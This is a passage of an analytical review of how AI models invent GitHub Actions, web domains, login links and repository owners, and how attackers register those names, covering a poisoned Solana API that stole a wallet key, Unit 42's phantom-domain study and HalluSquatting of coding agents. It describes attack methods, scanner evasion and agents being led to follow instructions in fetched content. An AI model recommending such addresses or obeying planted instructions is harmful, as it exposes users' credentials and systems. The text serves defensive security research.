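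If the assistant invented the owner and nobody holds that account name, GitHub cannot find the action and the workflow fails, so the developer learns of the mistake at the first run. If an attacker has registered the name and published an action there with a version called `v2`, the workflow succeeds. The attacker's code receives the deployment token and runs on the machine that holds the source code and the finished site, so it can copy the source and alter the site. It only has to upload the site as requested to avoid suspicion.

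### Tags, commits and the wrong project

The `v2` in the example is a tag, a label that maintainers attach to one saved state of the code, called a commit. They can move the tag to another commit, and many do so to keep `v2` pointing to the newest release in that series. GitHub looks up the tag at every run. The file could instead give the commit's hash, an identifier computed from the commit's contents and history. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes this approach, called pinning to a hash, as the best practice for security.

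*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) recounts an attack on a real action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, that made existing tags point to a malicious commit. The commit exposed many repositories' secrets in their build logs. Projects that used the tags ran the new code without changing their own files. A file that named an earlier, clean commit would have kept fetching that commit.

A branch is a line of development that changes with each new commit. If a tag and a branch have the same name, GitHub uses the branch by default, according to Li and Gao. A malicious maintainer could therefore replace a version without changing its tag.

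| Version in the CI file | The right project | An attacker's project |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Whatever the tag points to that day | Whatever the attacker chooses that day |
| Commit hash | The same genuine code at every run | The same attacker's code at every run |

A commit hash, like the hashes in a lockfile, fixes the code but doesn't identify its owner, so a developer who pins an action from the wrong owner runs the attacker's code at every build. Pinning does stop the attacker from replacing a harmless action with a malicious one after a review, but the hash doesn't cover any code the action downloads while it runs.

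Update tools can also change the pinned version. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing newer versions, in 69.2% of workflow histories. Such a tool looks for updates in the repository named in the workflow file, so if an attacker controls that repository, the tool would propose the attacker's next release too. The same study found a shift towards safer pinning, with about 7,100 fewer uses of version tags and 7,200 more of commit hashes.

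Pinning works better against an invented version of a genuine project. A maintainer can create a missing tag at any time, but in practice nobody can construct a commit that matches an invented hash. Opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, does not create a tag or branch in the project. A maintainer would have to do that, so Li and Gao overstate the danger when they suggest that an outsider could add the missing tag through a pull request.

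### How often the build steps were wrong

Li and Gao probably counted each action name once rather than every mention, though they don't say. Their rates of 70 to 96% do not mean that most steps in a typical file were invented. Most workflows start with GitHub's checkout action, and *Can LLMs Write CI?* (Ghaleb and Rathnayake, 2025) found that GPT-4o added it even when the task description did not include it. Counting every mention of this real action would pull the rate well below 96%. In a list of distinct names, it counts once, alongside hundreds of invented names that may each have appeared in a single file.

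Attackers could not have claimed all of the missing actions either, because only 15 to 35% of the accounts behind them were available to register. One account could again cover many references. For example, Meta's Llama model generated references to 26 actions under one nonexistent owner.

The version figures may count some correct answers as errors. SSCGuard treated a version as invented if it appeared in neither the project's tags nor its branches. A correct commit hash appears in neither, and the paper mentions no exception for hashes, so a model that followed the safest practice of pinning to a commit hash could have been marked wrong. For one action that deploys to the hosting service Heroku, GPT-4o-mini apparently named 3 versions that exist and 23 that do not.

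Unlike the other threats, code injection is possible even when every name in the file is correct. In Li and Gao's example, a workflow inserts the title of a pull request into a command, so the person who opens the pull request can put a command in the title and the machine will run it. One file from GPT-4o-mini had six such flaws.

### Later studies of AI-written workflows

No later study appears to have checked whether the actions in AI-written workflow files exist. Ghaleb and Rathnayake gave six models 1,318 task descriptions from GitHub's documentation and compared the resulting files with the documented answers. GPT-4o did best, but only 3% of its files matched exactly. In a sample of 90, its mistakes included missing steps and additions the description had not called for.

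*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined changes that five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, had proposed to public repositories by October 2025. CI files made up 7,817 of the 711,923 file changes (1.1%), and nearly all were for GitHub Actions. Workflow runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the agent had changed the CI configuration and 74.87% when it had not.

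This is indirect evidence that agents rarely leave invented actions in their finished work. A missing action makes the workflow fail, so frequent inventions should have lowered the success rate. But many of the changes may not have added an action, and agents can correct a name before they submit their work. An invented action that an attacker has already registered also wouldn't lower the success rate, because it runs normally. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers another 61,837 runs from agents' pull requests, but it also measures only whether the runs succeeded.

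### Webhooks and other endpoints

There appears to be no documented case in which a model invented a webhook or CI endpoint, someone registered it, and it then received data. Unit 42's build notification address is a hypothetical example. Li and Gao's study doesn't give a rate for these endpoints, because they counted the addresses of outside services together with script links and collected only actions and their versions from the CI files.

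The nearest case shows what the owner of such an address could receive. *What's your plan B?*, an undated post by Forelens, which sells software monitoring, describes an installer that tried to contact an unregistered domain whose name looked like a placeholder for a backup server. Forelens bought the domain and recorded the requests. Some came from web crawlers and automated attacks, but others contained passwords and login tokens, some apparently from companies' internal servers. The requests came in short bursts, which suggests that programs contacted the backup address only when their main server was unreachable, so ordinary tests would miss a mistake like this.

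Forelens does not know how the domain got into the software. It suggests AI-generated code as one possibility, along with code from a forum and a placeholder that a developer forgot to replace.

The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes a domain that many writers had used as an example in documentation and that now shows Windows users a page designed to make them run a malicious command. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found such domains in 349 AI agent skills and 359,000 GitHub files. An assistant trained on those files, or reading them, could repeat the domains without inventing anything.

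*Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that in November 2024, a program written by ChatGPT sent the private key of a user's cryptocurrency wallet to an endpoint run by thieves. The endpoint was already in operation, and the model had not made it up.

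## Wrong login links and a fake blockchain API: Netcraft's 2025 findings

Models also invent domains when people ask for a web page, such as their bank's login page. Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords or payments), tested this in 2025. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) reports the results and describes two cases where the dangerous site already existed. In one, an AI search engine recommended a phishing page. In the other, an attacker promoted a fake service for cryptocurrency programs, and its address appeared in other people's code.

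### Login pages for 50 brands

Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. The questions were simple. In one, for example, a user who had lost a bookmark asked for the right website. The models had no web search, so their answers relied on training data.

Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different host names on 97 registrable domains. Of these domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand and 5 (5%) to unrelated businesses. The other 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked (registered but showing only a holding page or advertisements) or otherwise inactive. None of the 97 was a phishing site at the time.

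The report's opening applies the 34% figure to the 131 host names, but the breakdown shows that it means 33 of the 97 domains. Rashid also concludes that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. This doesn't follow, because the count includes each domain only once, however often the models gave it. As with Li and Gao's build steps, the error rate per answer was probably well below the published figure.

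The 28 inactive domains are also an upper limit on how many an attacker could have registered, because parked domains already have owners and domains with no content may have them too. The sample is small compared with the 913 brands in Unit 42's later study of invented domains.

Credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies, though the report gives no figures by size. Rashid attributes this to smaller brands appearing less often in training data. If a credit union's web address rarely appears in that data, a model has to guess it from the name, and will be wrong if the address uses, say, the credit union's initials.

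An early check of ChatGPT's search feature by the security company Kaspersky fits this explanation. According to The Nation's *ChatGPT search*, the links were safe for Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and DHL, the five brands that phishers imitated most. Kaspersky suggested that the model's knowledge of well-known companies could act as a safeguard, though not a guaranteed one.

### A phishing page at the top of an answer

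When asked for the Wells Fargo login page, the AI search engine Perplexity put a convincing copy of the bank's site first and the real site further down. The copy was built on Google Sites, a free website builder.

Perplexity searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds, so it did not invent this address. The error came from which pages it retrieved and how it ranked them. The link would have passed an existence check because the page was live, and a check of the domain's age or reputation because the domain belongs to Google. A list of known phishing sites might have caught it, but such a list would not catch an invented domain that nobody has registered yet.

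Rashid blames the AI rather than search engine optimization (designing pages to rank highly in search results). But the report doesn't show what an ordinary search engine returned for the same question, so the fault could lie in the search index that Perplexity used. Other AI search engines share the weakness. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) reports that all the ones it tested produced harmful content based on malicious URLs.

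### The fake Solana service

In the case closest to software supply chains, an attacker set up a fake API for the Solana blockchain, a shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions. An API is an interface through which one program uses another's services. According to Rashid, programs that used the fake API sent their transactions to the attacker's wallet.

The attacker promoted the API through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake GitHub accounts shared a trading bot that contained the API's address. These accounts had biographies, photographs, social media profiles and believable coding histories. *Scam2Prompt* reports that documentation for the API also appeared on Postman, a platform for sharing APIs, and on Stack Exchange and Medium.

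The documentation also met a real demand, because many people wanted programs that could buy tokens on pump.fun, a popular Solana trading site with no official API for this. Genuine outside services took more work. With them, the user's program signs each transaction on the user's own computer and never sends out the private key, which gives whoever holds it complete control of the wallet. According to its documentation, the fake API needed only one request, but that request had to include the key. The documentation used the same words a developer would use to ask for such a program, so any search for the closest match was likely to find it.

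### How the address reached other people's code

The best-documented case is a theft in November 2024 involving code that ChatGPT wrote, which used the same API. The victim published the whole conversation, and *Scam2Prompt* reconstructs it. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain, then a harmless one that used a genuine Solana library. It introduced the fake API address only when the victim asked for a script that bought through pump.fun. The victim spent several rounds fixing errors in the script with ChatGPT without questioning the address, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it successfully. According to *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024), the victim traced the money to a wallet that had received more than $100,000.

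Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the theft a case of AI poisoning, which usually means planting material in a model's training data. Azuma also thought this was the likely cause. But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot shows a list of sources, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web.

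The dates support the editor's note. Yu found that somebody had registered the API's domain only two months before the theft, while the training data of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ended in October 2023. If the victim was using GPT-4o, the model could not have learned the address from that data. *Scam2Prompt* still uses the theft as its main example of contaminated training data. The address more probably came from a retrieval error, like the Wells Fargo link.

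The evidence about the copied code is weaker. Netcraft found at least five public projects whose developers had copied the malicious code, and some showed signs of AI coding tools, including the code editor Cursor. But those signs don't show where the address came from. The bot was public and ready to run, so a developer could easily have copied it from GitHub by hand and used Cursor for the rest of the project, or pasted in code from a tutorial and asked Cursor to adapt it. Rashid provides no conversations or change histories to settle this, and doesn't explain how Netcraft distinguished victims' projects from those of the attacker's own fake accounts.

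Rashid also writes that the copied projects are now feeding back into training data. The report gives no evidence of this, but models do learn scam addresses. For *Scam2Prompt*, researchers at the University of Toronto collected 28,570 pages from lists of known scam sites and had models turn them into coding requests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then answered the requests without web search. On average, 4.24% of the programs they wrote contained a URL that at least one of three scam detectors flagged.

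Every request came from a scam page and many named the scam site, so this is not the rate for everyday programming. All four models gave a malicious URL for 3,150 requests, 1,991 of which already contained a known scam address.

The team then gave seven models from 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had led all four earlier models to give malicious URLs. The share of requests that led to a malicious URL ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 40% of the requests, to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1. The range was nearly the same, 13.8% to 48.8%, for the 1,035 requests that named no scam site, so the models were not just repeating addresses from the question. Even with web search and instructions to check every URL, GPT-4o still had a rate of 29%, down from 50%.

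A model can memorize a planted address if the address stays online long enough to appear in its training data. The fake Solana API was still running in August 2025 under a slightly different domain, so models trained since then may have memorized it even if GPT-4o did not.

### Assistants with web search in 2026

Most popular assistants now search the web, so the 2025 login test no longer describes how people usually get links. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a new test, from June 2026, on the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a September test in which Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked where to buy the products of 151 brands. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations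 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that somewhat older models cited as sources.

| Test | Assistants | What counted as a bad link | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login pages, 2025 | GPT-4.1 models without search | A domain the brand does not control | 34% of distinct domains |
| Login pages, June 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | A malicious site | 0.28% of links, in 1.7% of answers |
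| Shops, September 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | A fake shop, a suspected counterfeit seller or an abandoned domain | About 9% of answers |
| Cited sources, published April 2026 | Ten models and research agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | A dead link with no archived copy | 3 to 13% of links, depending on the model |

The 2025 test found no malicious sites, and the 2026 report gives no rate for dead or unregistered domains, so the drop from 34% to under 1% between the two login tests doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. In the newer test, about 50 of 2,905 answers linked to a site that an attacker was already running. In one, Copilot's first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page. In another, a question about the official website of the retailer Kohl's returned a link to a fake shop.

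Netcraft expects attackers to focus on pages written to attract AI search tools, instead of registering domains that models invent. That is plausible, but the change in results between its two tests is not good evidence for it, because adding web search would by itself produce more live sites and fewer invented ones. Netcraft also sells the removal of attackers' sites.

Podqi's higher rate is partly due to its broader definition and more open questions. Perplexity gave risky sites in 15% of answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These figures include answers that warned the user about the site. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing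 brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

Risky links were still about twice as common for smaller brands as for well-known companies, according to Antipov. When assistants use web search, thin training data is probably not the only reason, since a small brand also has fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake one. Questions about regional shops and international delivery were the riskiest, with risky links in 16% of answers, and the assistants sometimes invented regional sites for brands that had none. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so a single round is a poor guide to what an assistant will do a few weeks later.

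Rao and colleagues also found that models with search still invent links. For four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, none of the dead links had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, which suggests the models made them up. For OpenAI's research agent, about two thirds of the dead links pointed to pages that had once existed. The method counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it. A more important limitation is that the study counted whole URLs rather than domains, so many of the dead links may be wrong paths on real websites, which an outsider usually can't take over. A link-checking tool in the study reduced the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers from 16.0% to 0.6%.

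The most relevant 2026 evidence on software comes from Microsoft, which in April identified cases where people asked chatbots for software downloads and received links to attackers' domains. The fake sites imitated common PC utilities such as HWMonitor, and TechRadar's *Threat actors are adapting social engineering and monetization strategies* reports that the downloads gave attackers remote access to the computer. Microsoft's evidence was indirect and relied partly on the malicious domains' traffic records, which referred to chatbot conversations, according to Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites*. Such records can show that some visitors came from a chatbot, but not how often chatbots recommended the sites.

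## Web domains that models invent: the Unit 42 study of 913 brands

In its login test, Netcraft counted the dead domains in a model's answers but did not track what happened to them afterwards. Unit 42 ran a much larger test in early 2026, then watched for anyone registering the domains the models had invented. Its results, published on June 30, 2026, include six cases in which criminals used such a domain.

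### How the study worked

An AI agent researched the real products, portals and developer resources of 913 brands in fields such as finance, health care, online shopping, government and gambling. It then wrote prompts for each brand that exploited known weaknesses of language models. For example, models tend to accept the premise of a question, so when asked for the address of a brand's billing portal, they may give one even if the brand has no such portal. They also tend to comply with requests that sound official, and to complete a story with invented details. A filter removed prompts that were too alike, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. This left 685,339 prompts, about 750 per brand.

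Unit 42 does not name the two models it tested. It describes one as a "mini-class" model from a major technology provider, released in April 2025, and the other as a "lite-class" model from a leading AI company, released that June. The descriptions fit OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both were small, cheap models, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The study does not mention web search, so the models probably answered without it.

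The researchers ran each model at three temperatures. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words. At 0.1 it nearly always picks the most likely word, so its answers tend to repeat from run to run. At 0.7 its answers vary somewhat, and at 1.5 it often picks unlikely words. The researchers ranked a domain higher if it appeared even at 0.1 or if both models produced it, since more users are then likely to receive it.

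The researchers discarded answers without a URL and looked up the host names in the rest in the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into servers' numerical addresses. If a host name existed, they checked the URL against records of known threats, scanned the page for malicious content, and compared the domain's registration details with the brand's. If the host name did not exist, they reduced the URL to its registrable domain and, if that domain was unregistered, added it to a watch list. The system compared this list with a feed of new registrations and ran new checks on any match. It removed domains that turned out to be harmless, for example because the brand itself had bought them.

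### What the models produced

The models produced 2.1 million different URLs, and 809,455 of them (37.28%) had host names that did not resolve to an address in DNS. The study divides these dead URLs into three groups, by whether the model invented the path, the subdomain or the registrable domain. In the table below, the figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

| | Model from April 2025 | Model from June 2025 | Both |
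|---|---|---|---|
| Different URLs | 1.2 million | About 1 million | 2.1 million |
| Did not resolve | 44.6% | 27.5% | 37.28% |
| Flagged as malicious | 0.64% | 0.56% | 0.61% |
| High risk | 2.08% | 1.67% | 1.90% |
| Dead URLs: invented path | 56.6% | About 35% | 49.7% |
| Dead URLs: invented subdomain | About 37% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| Dead URLs: invented domain | About 6% | 20.0% | 10.8% |

Like Netcraft's figure, the 37.28% counts each address only once, so it probably overstates how often an answer contains a dead address. Unit 42 does not publish the number of answers, so readers cannot work out a rate per answer.

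Temperature made less difference than the choice of model. The share of dead URLs was 34.64% at the lowest setting, 32.52% at the middle one and 43.10% at the highest. Most of the effect came from the highest setting, which few products would use. As with package names, lowering the temperature does not remove the problem.

The 13,229 URLs that the company's systems flagged as malicious were already in use when the researchers checked them. Two thirds led to malware and 16.2% to phishing pages. Most of the rest led to unwanted software such as adware, and 3.0% to servers that attackers use to control infected machines. The study does not explain how the models produced these addresses. Someone may have bought an obvious name years earlier, or a model may have memorized a scam address, as the models in the Toronto experiment did. Because the count is of URLs rather than domains, a single malicious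 domain could account for many of them.

### The count of 250,000 domains

Unit 42 reports that about 250,000 of the invented domains were unregistered, which would give attackers many to choose from, but its own breakdown does not seem to allow for that many. Only 10.8% of the dead URLs, about 87,630, are in the group with an unregistered registrable domain. Each URL has one registrable domain, so this group can contain at most about 87,630 unregistered domains. The other two groups should contain none, since the study describes them as wrong paths and subdomains on existing domains. That leaves at least 162,000 domains unaccounted for.

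The numbers are consistent if the breakdown sorts URLs by their form, not by who owns the domain. Any dead URL with a path would then count as a path error, and any with only a subdomain as a subdomain error. The chart's caption, which includes the phrase "URL Pattern distribution", is some evidence for this. Also, half of the failures are supposedly path errors, but DNS looks up only host names, so a wrong path on a real company's website could not make the lookup fail. On this reading, the unregistered domains could come from all 809,455 dead URLs, at about three URLs per domain, and the 250,000 could be correct.

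The researchers' description of their method supports this reading, since they say they took the parent domain from every dead URL and listed it if nobody owned it. But they also write that the path errors occurred on legitimate, registered domains, and the two statements cannot both be true. Perhaps the 250,000 includes parent domains that already had owners. In that case at most 87,630 were available, and only about 27,000 if each also appeared in about three URLs.

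Attackers would have had thousands of names to choose from in any case, but the comparison between the models is less certain. Unit 42 concludes that the June model gives attackers more domains to register, because 20.0% of its dead URLs had an invented domain. If the breakdown describes only the shape of the URLs, that figure shows that the model wrote more bare domains but doesn't show how many were available to register.

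### Why filters let a new domain through

Many companies filter which websites their employees and machines can open, and these filters rely heavily on reputation. Blocklists contain addresses that have already been reported. Threat feeds add a domain after researchers have seen it in an attack, and scoring systems need time to observe its traffic. A domain registered an hour ago has no record in any of them, so a filter that blocks only known threats lets it through.

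In the cases Unit 42 observed, attackers put malicious pages online within hours of registering the domain. They can also delay detection by showing harmless content to automated scanners and the fake page to people, or by putting the page behind a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated visitors.

Any new domain has a clean record, including one used for ordinary phishing. The study presents this as a special advantage of phantom domains, which it calls "born clean" because the name comes from the model's own vocabulary. Phantom domains would differ in how the victim gets the link. A phishing email has to pass a mail filter, which can check the sender and the wording, while a link from an AI assistant arrives through a tool that the company has approved.

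A stricter filter can block every domain for the first few weeks after registration. This would stop attacks that begin on the first day, but it would also block new businesses, and attackers can wait until the block ends. They can also buy a lapsed domain. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026), buyers registered about 65,000 lapsed domains a day in the first half of 2026, and some of them were criminals who wanted the domains' old traffic and reputation.

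### Two attacks on postal customers

On March 8, 2026, the models produced 13 URLs on an unregistered domain that resembled the address of a national postal service's online marketplace. Both models produced the domain at all three temperatures, and it went on the watch list that week. Someone registered the domain 23 days later, on March 31, and put up a copy of the marketplace. Unit 42 detected the registration the same day.

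The copy was a phishing kit, a ready-made set of files for running a fake site. The researchers named it Montana Empire after a phrase on its control panel. It copied products from the genuine shops to stay up to date, and collected card details and identity documents. For bank transfers, it displayed account numbers that the criminals could change through Telegram. When a bank sent the victim a one-time password, an operator could obtain it through the fake site and use it straight away.

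The criminals had left an archive of the kit on their server. It contained the project folder and session logs of an AI coding assistant, which had copied the shops, written the server code and built the Telegram controls. The logs, as the study describes them, contain no sign that the assistant also suggested the domain. Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that the attacker arrived at the domain through a language model's prediction, as Unit 42's own system did.

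The second case had the longest lead time. On February 18, 2026, the models produced an administration address on a domain that combined a postal service's name with the word "app". It appeared in five of the six combinations of model and temperature. Someone registered the domain 51 days later, on April 10, and immediately put up a close copy of the service's website. The page displayed a false 4.8-star rating and a claim of more than two million users, and it prompted visitors to download a malicious Android app. A direct download bypasses the malware checks of official app stores, where genuine postal apps are distributed.

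### The other four domains

Lead time in the table below means the interval between the first time the models produced a domain and its registration by an attacker.

| Target | Difference from the brand's name | Lead time | What the site did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal marketplace | One letter missing | 23 days | Collected card, bank and identity details |
| Postal service | Adds "app" | 51 days | Offered a malicious Android app |
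| Sports betting company | Adds "login" | 45 days | Collected logins from users in Bangladesh |
| Rival betting company | Adds "es" | 40 days | Used the same design for the same audience |
| European retail bank | Adds "empresas" (companies) | 35 days | No description published |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | Adds "business" | Minus 11 months | Collected logins from companies' IT staff |

One person or group registered both betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, through the same registrar, so watching for one name can help expose others.

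In the last case, the order was reversed. An attacker registered the Emirati bank's domain on April 1, 2025, about 11 months before the models produced the same name, and used it for nearly a year. The researchers examined the domain when somebody registered it again, and they count the case as historical proof that models and criminals arrive at the same names independently.

Unit 42 also argues that the models could not have learned these names from training data, because both models came out before the domains existed. This does not hold for the Emirati domain, which existed before the June model came out and probably before the April one. The European bank's domain was also a re-registration, so it must have had an earlier owner, perhaps the bank itself. A model that produces such a name may be repeating an old address from its training data. A re-registered domain may also have a history,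 so these two cases are poor examples of an attack that relies on the domain having none.

The study reports lead times of 18 to 51 days, but none of the cases it describes has an 18-day lead time. That figure may come from an employee benefits portal that appears in the study's list of malicious domains but nowhere else in the text.

### Names that attackers might have chosen anyway

The strongest doubt about these cases is that the attackers may have thought of the names without a model. Gurucul's *Montana Empire* (2026), a security company's copy of the first notice about the phishing kit, gives the domain in full. URLert, a service that rates websites, lists the marketplace's real address. The two differ by one missing letter, so the fake domain was an ordinary typosquat that any program listing likely misspellings of a brand's domain would have predicted.

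The marketplace had other imitators. Gridinsoft, another website-checking service, recorded a copy of the marketplace's home page on a different domain, then four days old. The kit's server also held files for a second brand, which suggests that its operators were targeting several brands.

The other five names are combosquats, which *ClaimMirage* (2026) defines as brand names combined with other words. Criminals were registering such names long before chatbots existed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017) describes brand names followed by a country code or a word such as "rebates", on domains that led to fake surveys or were used to earn commissions by deception. A criminal spreading a fake postal app could easily think of adding "app" to the postal service's name without a chatbot's help.

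People register domains that imitate brands so often that a long list of likely names should match a few by chance. In December 2019, before AI chatbots were widely used, Palo Alto Networks' detector found 13,857 new domains that imitated major brands, or about 450 a day. Almost 19% were malicious, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020). At 450 a day, people would register about 23,000 in 51 days. The current rate may be higher, since GBHackers' *Threat Actors Register Over 26,000 Domains Imitating Brands to Deceive Users* (2025) reports 26,328 domains for text-message phishing alone in March 2025.

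The Unit 42 study has no comparison group, so it does not show whether attackers register model-invented domains more often than names made by simple rules. The researchers could have used rules such as dropping a letter or adding "login" to generate an equally long list for the same brands, then counted how many names on each list attackers registered. Churilov's experiment with package names included a similar comparison, although it was too small to settle much. Unit 42 also does not report how many domains on its watch list were bought, or how many of the buyers were harmless.

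People also make these mistakes when they write links. An earlier paper, whose abstract Schneier on Security reproduces in *Exploiting Mistyped URLs* (2024), used the term "phantom domain" for unregistered domains that real web pages link to by mistake. In The Conversation's *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat*, the paper's researchers report finding more than 572,000 of them. A model trained on those pages can pick up the misspellings, so the missing letter in the marketplace's address may have started as a person's typo.

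The researchers' best answer is that users are in danger if a model tends to give them an address that a criminal owns, even if the criminal picked the name by intuition. This argument is good, and the Emirati case illustrates it, but it doesn't show that attackers are registering these domains to catch traffic from AI systems, as the study's opening claims. None of the six cases includes a victim who got the link from an AI assistant, or a server log showing visits from one. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further than the evidence. Its AI-generated summary attributes stolen credentials to attackers exploiting invented domains.

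### Invented links in ordinary use

Unit 42's prompts exploited the models' weaknesses, so its rates do not apply to everyday questions. Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, probably the same as Unit 42's April model, ordinary research questions with web search. Of the 296 links it cited, 7.4% were dead and had no archived copy, while 44.6% of the URLs in Unit 42's test were dead. The prompts, search tool and definition of a dead link all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the prompts alone.

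Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from 2026, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both cases, only 1 to 2% of the links that the assistants cited were apparently invented. Most cited links came straight from search results, which leaves a model fewer links to invent. This suggests that search removes much of the weakness that Unit 42 calls "inherently unpatchable".

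However, assistants do not always search. GPT-5.3 used search for only 140 of the 1,000 prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it for 825. An assistant that gives an address without searching can invent one, as the models in the domain study did. A coding assistant filling in a configuration file may well skip the search too, because it is writing code and nobody has asked it for a source.

The researchers can fairly say that they were imitating an attacker, who would also choose prompts that make models fail. They based the questions on real services, and the published examples are short and plausible, such as a request for a billing portal where customers can update their payment method. The study is therefore a reasonable way to find out which names the models will invent, though it cannot show how many users would receive them.

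### From shoppers to build systems

The attacks confirmed in the study were aimed at people, although its subtitle calls invented domains a route into the software supply chain. The victims were shoppers, postal customers, gamblers and, in the Emirati case, companies' IT staff, who had to type a password or install an app. As far as the study shows, no developer's program sent data to these domains and no build system downloaded anything from them. The study's example of a webhook that could leak build secrets is hypothetical.

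Unit 42 calls the Montana Empire kit a definitive illustration of the risk to developers because criminals built it with a coding assistant. This shows that criminals use AI to write software, which is a different problem from developers receiving a bad address.

Better evidence comes from another published prompt in the same case, which asked for the marketplace's payment sandbox, a test system to which developers connect their own shops. The model answered with an API address under a subdomain of the domain that the criminals later bought. They used the domain to deceive shoppers, but from March 31 they could also have created that subdomain and received whatever a developer's program sent there, including test credentials or, if the program was misconfigured, real ones. There is no sign that they tried.

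The researchers add that AI agents would be easier victims than people. A person who reaches a phishing page still has to enter a password, while an agent that fetches a page may follow instructions hidden in it, or send out secrets, before anyone looks. This danger is plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers could have done so by registering a few of the invented domains, serving a blank page, and counting the requests from coding tools.

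### What a watch list can do

A watch list lets a defender act before an attack. A filter can block an unregistered domain with almost no disruption, because no genuine website uses it. The brand can also buy the domain. With 250,000 domains for 913 brands, each brand would have to buy about 270 on average. At The Conversation's figure of roughly A$10 per phantom domain, that would cost about A$2,700 for the first year. A bank could afford this, but the list would grow with every new model and set of prompts.

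The lead times depend mostly on when the company ran its test. If it had asked the same questions a month earlier and got the same names, every lead would be a month longer. The lead times show that a list from February or March was still useful in April, but not how much time defenders will usually have.

Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in these results. In *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users*, Singh, a product manager at the company, presents the watch list as part of its web filter and invites readers to book a demonstration. Singh also argues that ordinary brand monitoring cannot protect against domains that do not exist yet. This is too sweeping, since a monitor that lists misspellings in advance could have included the marketplace's address with the missing letter.

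The company has published fingerprints of the phishing kit and the fake app, offers the full domain names on request, and has shared its findings with other security firms, so outsiders can confirm that the attacks took place. However, they cannot confirm that the models produced the names first, because the dates come from the company's own records, and Gurucul's copy of the April notice describes the AI-built kit without mentioning a prediction. For future cases, the company could fix this by regularly publishing a cryptographic hash of its watch list, which would let it prove later which names had been on the list without revealing them beforehand.

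## Repository owners and agent skills that models guess

People usually refer to an open-source project by its name alone, but its GitHub address also contains the owner's name. If someone tells a coding agent to clone a project (copy its repository to their computer) and gives only the project's name, the agent has to search for the owner or let the model guess. If the guess is wrong and an attacker controls that account, the agent downloads the attacker's files and may follow instructions in them.

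Spira, Cohen and colleagues measured this risk in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026). They call the attack HalluSquatting. They also cover agent skills and test whether a wrong name can give an attacker control of the user's computer. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls.

### New projects and old ones

The researchers first gave six models the name of a project and asked for the command to clone it. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all without web search. Each model answered 100 times for each of 15 projects. Ten were 2025 projects from GitHub's list of trending repositories. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018 and were among the most popular on the site.

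The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the recent projects and 0.9% of the time for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of recent project and model, the model never gave the right owner.

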